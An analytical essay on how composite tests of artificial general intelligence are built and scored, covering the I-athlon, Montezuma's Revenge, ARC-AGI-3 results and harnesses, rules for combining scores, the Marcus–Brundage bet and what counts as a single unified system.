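In January 2015, about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to discuss what should replace the Turing test. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test Bring on the Turing Decathlon* traces much of their dissatisfaction to the publicity around Eugene Goostman. According to Scientific American, they agreed on a competition with several events because no single test can measure intelligence, just as none can measure athletic ability. Winograd schemas were to be one event, and the other candidates included school exams and a construction task.

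*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposes a composite test modelled on the Olympic decathlon, whose competitors rarely beat specialists at any one event but do well across all ten. It suggests 21 possible events, including translation, planning, understanding videos and controlling an unfamiliar body.

In one event, the system would have to put the shuffled frames of a video back in order. A program would generate a new puzzle for every contest, could make it harder by blurring the pictures, and would score the answers. Crowds of human volunteers would set the first four levels of proficiency, and a fifth level would be clearly superhuman.

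Adams and colleagues worried about what they called a "switch system", a collection of narrow programs with a switch that selects the right one for each event. They therefore wanted each event to combine a few abilities, because narrow programs are easier to build for tests of a single ability. A developer who knows the events could still build a narrow program for each one.

Generated puzzles prevent a system from memorising the answers. But a developer with access to the generator could train a system on millions of puzzles of the same type. Chollet raises this objection to benchmarks that test many known tasks. Automatic scoring also restricts what the contest can include. A program can easily check the order of video frames, but the proposed imagination event, in which contestants invent a plausible scenario and earn more for a richer one, would be hard to score automatically.

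### Long projects, learning and physical work

The four criteria in the stronger Metaculus set do not clearly require a system to learn anything lasting, though the weaker set at least includes learning a video game. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model that cannot develop new capabilities for itself could still meet the stronger criteria. A judge in the two-hour Turing test could teach the system an invented game, but the system could forget it as soon as the conversation ended. A system that forgot every correction this way would be hard to work with, even if it did well in exams.

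*A Definition of AGI* covers this gap with its memory domain, but it leaves out physical skills in order to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. The I-athlon includes a body, but it may be a virtual one in a game such as Minecraft. An earlier proposal, *Is the Turing test Still Relevant*, described a "Cognitive Decathlon" for systems with bodies. Of the sets of criteria compared here, only the stronger Metaculus set requires a system to handle a real object.

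None of these sets includes a project that lasts for months. The closest item in *A Definition of AGI* is a planning puzzle about a 14-day trip to three cities, which a system can solve in one sitting. On a real project, such as running a study or maintaining a large program, the goals change and early mistakes may not show up for weeks. A system could solve every APPS problem and still be unable to manage such a project. A six-month project would test this directly, but the developer might replace the system before the examiners finished marking its work.

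## Games as tests of learning

A video game can show within hours whether a system can learn, while a six-month project is too slow for a test. Designers can invent rules that no player has met before, and software can score the player without a judge. Software can also count every move, which shows how much experience the player needed. Researchers call a learner that needs little experience sample-efficient, and a limit on practice would identify the more sample-efficient of Chollet's two chess players.

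### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which an explorer searches a pyramid for treasure. In most Atari games, a beginner scores almost at once. In Breakout, for example, a player who moves the bat at random will soon hit the ball, break a brick and score, and a program can learn from this to do it more often. Montezuma's Revenge has what researchers call sparse rewards. The first points come from a key on the far side of the opening room, and to reach it the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by a rope, get past a rolling skull and climb up again. Many mistakes are fatal. The score stays at zero until the explorer gets the key, so a program can't use it to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

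Suppose reaching the key took 12 correct choices in a row, with eight options each time. A player choosing at random would succeed on average once in about 69 billion (8^12) attempts. If each attempt lasted three seconds, the player could make 120,000 attempts in 100 hours and would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of reaching the key in that time.

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) showed in the 2010s that one learning method could master many Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimated how many points each action would eventually bring, and it explored by choosing some actions at random. This approach worked well in Breakout but earned almost no points in Montezuma's Revenge.

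Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber built, records the places it has reached in a game. It returns to a promising one and explores from there, so it doesn't have to repeat a lucky series of jumps by chance. It scored far higher than expert human players, but its best-known version returned to places by reloading a saved copy of the game, which a human player can't do. DeepMind's Agent57 didn't use saved copies. Its designers gave it an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, which kept it exploring when its score wasn't rising. It beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, although it learned each game separately and needed an enormous amount of practice.

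### A hundred hours of play

Metaculus requires the system to learn from the screen image and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms. It does not require a high score, which a player could get by collecting treasure without exploring every room. The condition about controls would presumably rule out reloading saved copies of the game, which Go-Explore did.

The 100-hour limit on practice is much stricter than any limit on the record-setting systems. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, and DQN, Go-Explore and Agent57 all used far more. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2, almost four million times as much practice. For a person, however, 100 hours is generous, equal to two and a half weeks of full-time play.

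Researchers who study sample efficiency often use a stricter setting, Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of play per game. Metaculus allows 100 hours. Even so, a program that does well on easier games in two hours might not find its way through all 24 rooms in 100 hours, because many of the easier games give points from the start.

The limit applies only to time spent playing, not to what a language model has read about the game. People have written about Montezuma's Revenge for decades, so a model has probably read where the key is, what the skull does and how the rooms connect. Metaculus caps the number of SAT exams in a system's training data, but not the number of walkthroughs of the game.

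The criterion still has some value if the system has read a guide, because turning written advice into action is a useful general ability. A player who knows about the skull still has to time the jump. But the hours of play would no longer show how quickly the system learns, because it would have done much of the learning beforehand. Testers could check for this by rearranging the rooms and changing what the objects do, for example by making the key kill the explorer and the skull open doors. A system that had learned by playing could learn the changed game too, while one that relied on a walkthrough would keep trying to collect the key.

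Language-model agents can already play some commercial games well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a game with widely available walkthroughs, using only the screen. The model also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though it may have known the first game in the series. No developer appears to have published an attempt at Montezuma's Revenge by a language-model agent under the 100-hour limit.

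### Games that nobody has played before

Testers can avoid the problem of walkthroughs by using new games. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in the 2010s, did this with simple games written in a special description language. The organisers could produce new games quickly and tested programs on ones that the entrants hadn't seen. But in the competition's best-known track, each program had a simulator that showed the result of any move, so it could play well by searching through possible moves without working out the rules for itself.

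ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, gives the player no simulator and no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games that the foundation's own studio built for the benchmark. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the coloured shapes are, what the keys do and how to win. For example, a player might press a key, see a bar grow longer, notice that another bar is the same length as a gap, and guess that the aim is to make the bars fit.

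The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green meaning "go". Players need only basic ideas that people share, for example that objects persist, bounce and block each other.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that a player may win it by accident, which gives the early feedback that Montezuma's Revenge lacks. Random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 tries. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned, and the designers wanted random play to win them no more than once in 10,000 tries.

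The designers also tested whether two games were different enough by comparing the length of one program that solved both with the total length of two programs that each solved one. If the single program could be less than half that total, the games probably shared too much of their logic.

ARC Prize publishes only 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and their rules are deliberately different. ARC Prize did this because the public and hidden puzzles in the earlier benchmarks resembled each other, so a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on them. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although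 the prompt never mentioned that code.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system can't get a high score by trying everything. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 115%. A system that uses twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

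Suppose a system finishes four levels of a six-level game. It takes as many actions as people do on the first two and twice as many on the next two. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or about 23%, although it finished two-thirds of the levels.

The human standard comes from paid members of the public playing each game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. A game that only one person in five could finish would still have a 62% chance of being kept.

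For each level, *h* is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. People who gave up don't count, so an average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human figure, but the scoring method makes a score well below 100% likely.

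The efficiency score also counts only actions in the game. A system can compute for any length of time between moves without affecting its score, and the score is not adjusted for what the system learned in training. The score therefore measures sample efficiency within one game. Chollet's definition of intelligence is broader because it also accounts for prior knowledge.

### Results in 2026

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If each game had six levels, a model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as people, would score about the same. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%.

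Scores then rose very quickly. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test.

The table also includes later scores that Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*. The middle column shows results from the Standard harness, which is what ARC Prize now calls the one set-up it uses for every company's models.

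| Model | Reported | Common set-up | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different tests. Some reports compared the two figures, and the article acknowledges that The Next Web's launch coverage did too. On the common set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two models from the same company less than two months apart.

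With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model works out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

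These results are good evidence that current models can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. They don't show how much a developer prepared for this type of game, because ARC Prize can't inspect the training data. The semi-private games could also leak, since ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to test the models.

### Two harnesses

After GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, OpenAI looked into how the Standard harness makes it hard for a model to keep its reasoning from one turn to the next. Before each move, the model reasons privately and then sends a reply containing the move and any notes. The harness kept the replies but discarded the private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit within that limit.

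Suppose the model works out that a red square opens doors only after the player has touched a blue one. It can use this on the next move if it records the rule in its notes, but a reply containing only "move left" would not preserve it.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol after changing its software to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same settings for every company to keep comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of result. The Provider Adapter harness lets each model use the memory features its developer built.

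The next table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

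The model did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It can evidently work out almost all the games, so its failures on the Standard harness must come mostly from losing track of what it has already found out. That harness tests both learning and the ability to choose what to write down when everything else will be forgotten.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under the Standard conditions. Those conditions also let researchers compare models from different companies without also comparing their memory software. But the human testers, who had no notepad, could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, at least for memory within a game. It doesn't give a model lasting memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero in *A Definition of AGI*.

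*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that, besides preserving memory, a harness can provide tools, organise planning and run a whole sequence of moves with code, and that the benchmark leaves all these choices open. Each choice lets developers build their own understanding of the games into the system.

Scores achieved with a harness can be misleading, as ARC Prize showed before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games but was useless in others.

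The adapter differs from a tailored strategy because its features weren't made for these games. OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The adapter worked on nearly all the hidden games, while a tailored strategy would have helped with only some. Preserving a model's reasoning is more like giving it a memory than telling it what to do next.

### Entrants built for the benchmark

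A specially built system can also do well on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning entries can run offline. According to ARC Prize, the team's leading entry in June used a small, freely available language model. Its software turned each screen into data that a program could read, and the model then played by writing and running Python code.

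These entries have changed a lot since ARC Prize's preview contest in 2025. The winner, from the same team, predicted which actions would change the screen and kept trying those until it won by chance or ran out of attempts. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. A program that writes code to model a game comes much closer to learning its rules, but its human designers had already worked out that modeling the game was a good way to play.

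Most academic researchers can't use the hidden games. *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) had to use the 25 public ones. *Schema*'s agent writes programs that model an unknown game, while *VISTA* presents the games to a model visually. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of generality, because developers can study those games. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves people had made.

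### Other ways to build a suite

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show why a system failed. The system might have misread the grid, failed to discover the rules, or known the rules and planned badly. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents its games in short pieces of text, which removes most of the visual difficulty. It also runs games with and without the rules supplied. If a model wins only when it has the rules, its problem is discovering the rules, not planning.

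They also wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games to find out how much of the games' difficulty comes from vision. The copies couldn't be exact, because some puzzles depend on how shapes fit together in space. The same problem would arise with Montezuma's Revenge, since a written description of the first room would not capture the jump the player has to make.

ARC-AGI-3's games are also more clearly defined than most of what people have to learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and it didn't claim that GPT-6 Astra's score made the model an AGI. Faisal reports that the organisation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

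*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes an open-ended suite based on games that people play. Games made for entertainment can include bluffing, stories, jokes and luck, so they cover far more of human life than coloured grids do. They also assume the player knows what a sword or a shop is for. A model that has read about thousands of similar games starts with an advantage that a count of its moves doesn't show.

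## Turning several results into one verdict

A test made up of a game, an exam and a conversation produces several results, and the organisers need a rule for combining them into one verdict. Two people who agree on every score can still disagree about which system did better if they use different rules.

### Five rules and two systems

Suppose two systems take four tests, each scored out of 100. System A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10, while system B scores 70 on all four. The table applies five common rules to these scores, with a threshold of 75 for the last two.

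| Rule | Definition | System A | System B | Can strength make up for weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by their number | 70 | 70 | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the *n* scores and take the *n*th root | 52 | 70 | Partly, but never for a zero |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10 | 70 | No |
| Required number of criteria | Count the scores that reach 75 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Yes, but only up to the number of failures allowed |
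| All criteria (the conjunctive rule) | Pass only if every score reaches 75 | Fail | Fail | No |

B scores higher than A on the geometric mean and the minimum, but A meets more criteria and would pass a test that required three out of four. Their arithmetic means are equal, and neither passes under the conjunctive rule.

The verdict depends on both the threshold and the rule. If the organisers lowered the threshold to 65, B would meet all four criteria and A would still fail. When every test has the same threshold, a system passes the conjunctive rule if its lowest score reaches that threshold. Thresholds also discard information. B misses the original threshold by only five points on each test, but it meets no more criteria than a system that scored zero on all four.

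The rules also give developers different incentives. Suppose A's developer has time to add ten points to one score. The arithmetic mean rises by 2.5 points whichever score it is. The geometric mean rises by about 1.4 points if a 90 becomes 100, and by about 10 points if the 10 becomes 20. The minimum rises only if the 10 improves. A developer judged by the arithmetic mean may therefore work on whichever score is easiest to raise, even if it is already high.

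Organisers can also combine rules, as Metaculus does by setting both an average and a minimum for each subject in its MMLU criterion.

### An equal-weighted score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses an arithmetic mean of scores in ten domains, so each domain counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. The project's website still listed these figures in August 2026, although OpenAI had released newer models by then.

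Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. Because the score is an average, it can reach 100% only if every domain does, so the final verdict follows the conjunctive rule. Below 100%, strong domains can make up for weak ones, as GPT-5's mathematics score makes up for its zero in long-term memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they say this "amnesia" would severely limit it. They compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

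They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. A ranks ahead of B if the fourth test's weight is below a quarter, and B ranks ahead if it is above a quarter. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the scores could therefore choose the winner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten domains are less open to this because they were fixed in advance, based on a psychological theory.

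*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but weights the results differently. Half of its generality score comes from the average of four cognitive domains, and the other half from a single domain for sensing and movement. A language model with full marks in the four cognitive domains and zero for sensing and movement would score 50%. If all five domains had equal weight, it would score 80%.

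### Penalising an uneven profile

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average is the wrong rule because a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain. His alternative uses a family of averages, called power means, that give more or less weight to low scores. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p becomes a very large negative number. Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p between −1 and 1, then averages the results.

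The table shows Fourati's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with A and B for comparison.

| Value of p | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 70 | 70 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 70 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 52 | 70 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 51 | 70 | 7 | 24 |

He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the published total of 57%. His own measure gives it 24%, mainly because it scores zero on memory storage. He also calculates that if a hypothetical successor scored 30% on memory storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else, the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

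The measure is meant to be this sensitive to low scores, but scores of exactly zero cause a problem. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati gets 16 because he replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks so that the formulas work. The same profile would get about 31 if he had used one-thousandth, and about 8 if he had used one-billionth. No test can measure differences that small, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from the exact figure.

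The result also depends on how finely the tester divides abilities. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its arithmetic mean for the domain is 80%, but Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6.3%, which seems too harsh for a model that knew science and history well. In other cases, the breakdown reveals an important weakness. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 was later built to test.

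Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives the model than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to the 7% his measure gives it. This is weak evidence because it rests on two models and a different benchmark for each. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also soon rose quickly, and there is no reason to expect a measure of balance across ten domains to match the percentage on one set of puzzles.

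### Eight tasks out of ten

Counting the criteria a system meets avoids the difficulty with zeros, because a failure counts the same whether the system scored 0 or 74. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used this rule for a public bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The table groups the tasks by the level of ability they require.

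| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
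| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from mathematical papers into a form that software can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both men accept will decide, which may take months. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage suggest means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

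Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Only six tasks are at the two lower levels, so a winning system must complete at least two of the four hardest, which almost no human could do. But the rule lets a system fail any two tasks, including the easiest. A system that couldn't follow a film or a novel would still win the bet for Brundage if it did everything else, including the Nobel-calibre science.

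Allowing two failures keeps one badly chosen task from deciding the bet. The mathematics task, however, requires getting all 20 test papers right.

The bet is still open. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but most of the models discussed here did not exist yet. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus also predicted no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Neither side appears to have published a tally since then. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video game task may be within reach, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

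### Separating capability from generality

A simple count gives the same weight to missing a Nobel prize, which is normal for people, as to misunderstanding a film, which is not. Averages and minimums have the same problem, since a low score may mean only that the test was hard, not that the system is weak. Hernández-Orallo (2018) addresses this in the research notes *I.G.* by measuring results against task difficulty.

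He calls a system general if it succeeds on nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails on everything beyond that. He settles on this definition after considering the variance, a standard measure of how far scores spread around their average. Low variance would indicate a general system if all the tests were equally hard, but any system should do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so some variation is normal.

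To calculate this, let r(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system handles acceptably. Plotting r(h) against h gives a curve, and capability, written ψ, is the area under it. A second quantity, m, adds up the same successes but weights each one by its difficulty:

ψ = ∫ r(h) dh

m = ∫ h · r(h) dh

generality = 1 / √(2m − ψ²)

For a given capability, m is smallest when the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Then 2m equals ψ², so the square root is zero and generality is infinite. Failing an easy task and solving a harder one instead raises m and lowers generality.

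Capability and generality can therefore vary separately. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 3 is as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10, but it is much less capable.

This measure can reverse the earlier comparison of A and B. Suppose the four tests cover four levels of difficulty, each one unit wide, and each score is the percentage of tasks solved at that level. The next table shows the results when A's low score is on the hardest test and when it is on the easiest.

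| System | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| A, with 10 on the hardest test | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| A, with 10 on the easiest test | 2.8 | 0.42 |

If system A fails only on the hardest tasks, it is almost twice as general as system B, which gets 30% wrong even on the easiest test. But A is less general than B if it fails on the easiest tasks. The geometric mean and the minimum would rank B first in both cases.

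The measure needs a scale of difficulty, however, and different scales give different results. Hernández-Orallo says testers can derive the scale from the features of the tasks or from how a population performs on them. If the population is human, multiplying two eight-digit numbers mentally is very hard and following a film is easy, though the multiplication is trivial for a computer.

### Abilities that do not line up on a human scale

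Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude from such differences that there is no single scale of general intelligence. They hold that a system's general intelligence depends on how many kinds of goal it can achieve by using information, and in how many kinds of environment. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. Any formula for a total score, including one that penalises serious weaknesses, has an equally plausible alternative that gives a very different result.

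Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. It can do far better than people at one task and then make an error on another that hardly any person would make. They argue that if intelligence has many dimensions, such an error on an easy task shows only that the system has a blind spot. If intelligence were a single quantity, the same error would show that the system had very little of it.

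The main example is software that identifies objects in photographs. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet the software gives the wrong label. Experiments in 2019 found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This weakens critics' conclusion that such programs don't understand what they are labelling. Optical illusions show that humans also make systematic visual mistakes, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

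The same reasoning applies to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say this doesn't justify assuming that a machine with the same score has those abilities.

The second point supports composite tests because it is a reason to test each ability directly. The first point is a reason not to let one failed criterion decide the verdict. That reason is strongest when the criterion is narrow, such as resolving pronouns in odd sentences. It is weaker for something like long-term memory, because a system that can't store new memories will fail at many different goals, which makes it less general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

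### When the weak spot decides the outcome

Supporters of a minimum-based rule can reply that, whatever a failure implies about intelligence, someone using the system will eventually give it a kind of task it does badly. Suppose A's and B's scores are their percentage chances of success on four kinds of task. Either system will succeed, on average, on 70% of tasks spread evenly over the four kinds. But if a user gives A 20 tasks, each equally likely to be of any kind, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will be of the kind A usually fails.

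Uneven scores matter more when a job needs all four abilities. If the job includes one task of each kind, and success on one doesn't affect success on another, system A completes the job 7% of the time and system B 24%. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as these completion rates, which is a practical reason to use it.

Against an opponent who knows a system's weak spot, only its lowest score matters, because the opponent will choose tasks that exploit that weakness. Suppose a company has A handle its post, and A's weak spot is recognising forged invoices. Once fraudsters discover this, they will send forged invoices, and A's success rate on their letters will be 10%. The public exploited OpenAI Five's weaknesses in the same way once they found ways to beat it, as does an adversarial judge in a Turing test.

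This is a good argument for using the minimum to decide what people can safely rely on a system to do. It is less convincing as an argument about intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of it. A user who knows A's weak spot can also give A only the tasks it does well, where it succeeds 90% of the time and beats B.

Some people include a minimum standard in their definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, treat resistance to systematic failure as an essential criterion and say that current systems don't meet it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is far more optimistic but uses a similar standard. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says he expects AGI to remain "jagged", with a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

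A minimum score is useful only if the list of tasks is limited. A long enough list would give every system a minimum of zero, and people too, since hardly anyone can calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head. Fourati rejects the minimum as his main measure partly because it doesn't reflect progress outside the weakest area.

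## Why one system meeting every criterion is harder

Composite tests that require every criterion to be met usually also require one integrated system to produce all the results. Without this second requirement, four companies could pass a four-criterion test by each building a program for one criterion, even though none of them had built a general system.

The requirement makes a pass a much stronger claim. Compare two statements:

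- For every criterion, there is a system that meets it.
- There is a system that meets every criterion.

If one system meets every criterion, each criterion has a system that meets it, but the reverse doesn't follow. For each of the ten decathlon events, an athletics club may have a member who reaches the standard, even if no member reaches it in all ten. If M(s, c) means that system s meets criterion c, the weaker statement is ∀c ∃s M(s, c) and the stronger one is ∃s ∀c M(s, c).

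Anyone ticking off criteria as results are reported can easily confuse criteria met by different systems with criteria met by a single system. Some people argue, for example, that three different models have already met three of the criteria in Metaculus's weaker question. Even if they are right, any one of those models may not have met more than one criterion.

### What counts as one system

Metaculus requires a "single unified software system" that is "not simply … cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees during the video game. These explanations are meant to show integration, so introspection isn't a separate requirement.

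This excludes the "switch system" that worried Adams and colleagues. The examples about explanation alone wouldn't exclude it, because a developer could add a language model that reads the game program's log and comments on it in fluent English.

Other arrangements are harder to classify. The table gives a plausible reading of Metaculus's wording for six of them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

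| Arrangement | Is it unified? |
|---|---|
| Four narrow programs and a switch | No |
| A router that sends each request to one of several general-purpose models | Unclear, because none of the parts specialises in one task |
| One model that uses tools, such as a calculator | Probably, unless a tool does the whole task |
| One model with a different prompt or harness for each task | Unclear, because the developer may have put much of the solution into the prompt or harness |
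| Four copies of one model, each fine-tuned for one task | Probably not, although they have the same origin |
| One model fine-tuned on all four tasks | Yes, on a literal reading |

These cases occur in practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Most users would have called the combination one system. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on which harness it used.

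Traders disagreed about the requirement that one system meet every criterion in the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold. One bet against weak AGI arriving by then because of Montezuma's Revenge and the need for a unified system. Another thought that only the Turing test and unification remained to be met, and called unification "somewhat subjective".

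A single system also has to meet every condition attached to the criteria. One trader pointed out that current language models have probably all seen SAT questions in training, and that no developer would remove those questions just to satisfy Metaculus. A model could therefore do every task on the list well enough and still not qualify.

### A system that is unified but not general

A more serious objection from critics of the Metaculus question is that a developer could fine-tune an existing language model on Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, Montezuma's Revenge and imitating people. The same network would handle all four tasks, and nobody could point to a separate part that plays the game. The model could also explain its answers. But it might have learned nothing that would help with a fifth task, and the extra training might have made it worse at many others.

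Metaculus's definition also requires "a single system applicable to many problems", and a strict reader could reject the fine-tuned model on that ground. But the definition doesn't specify how many problems or how to check.

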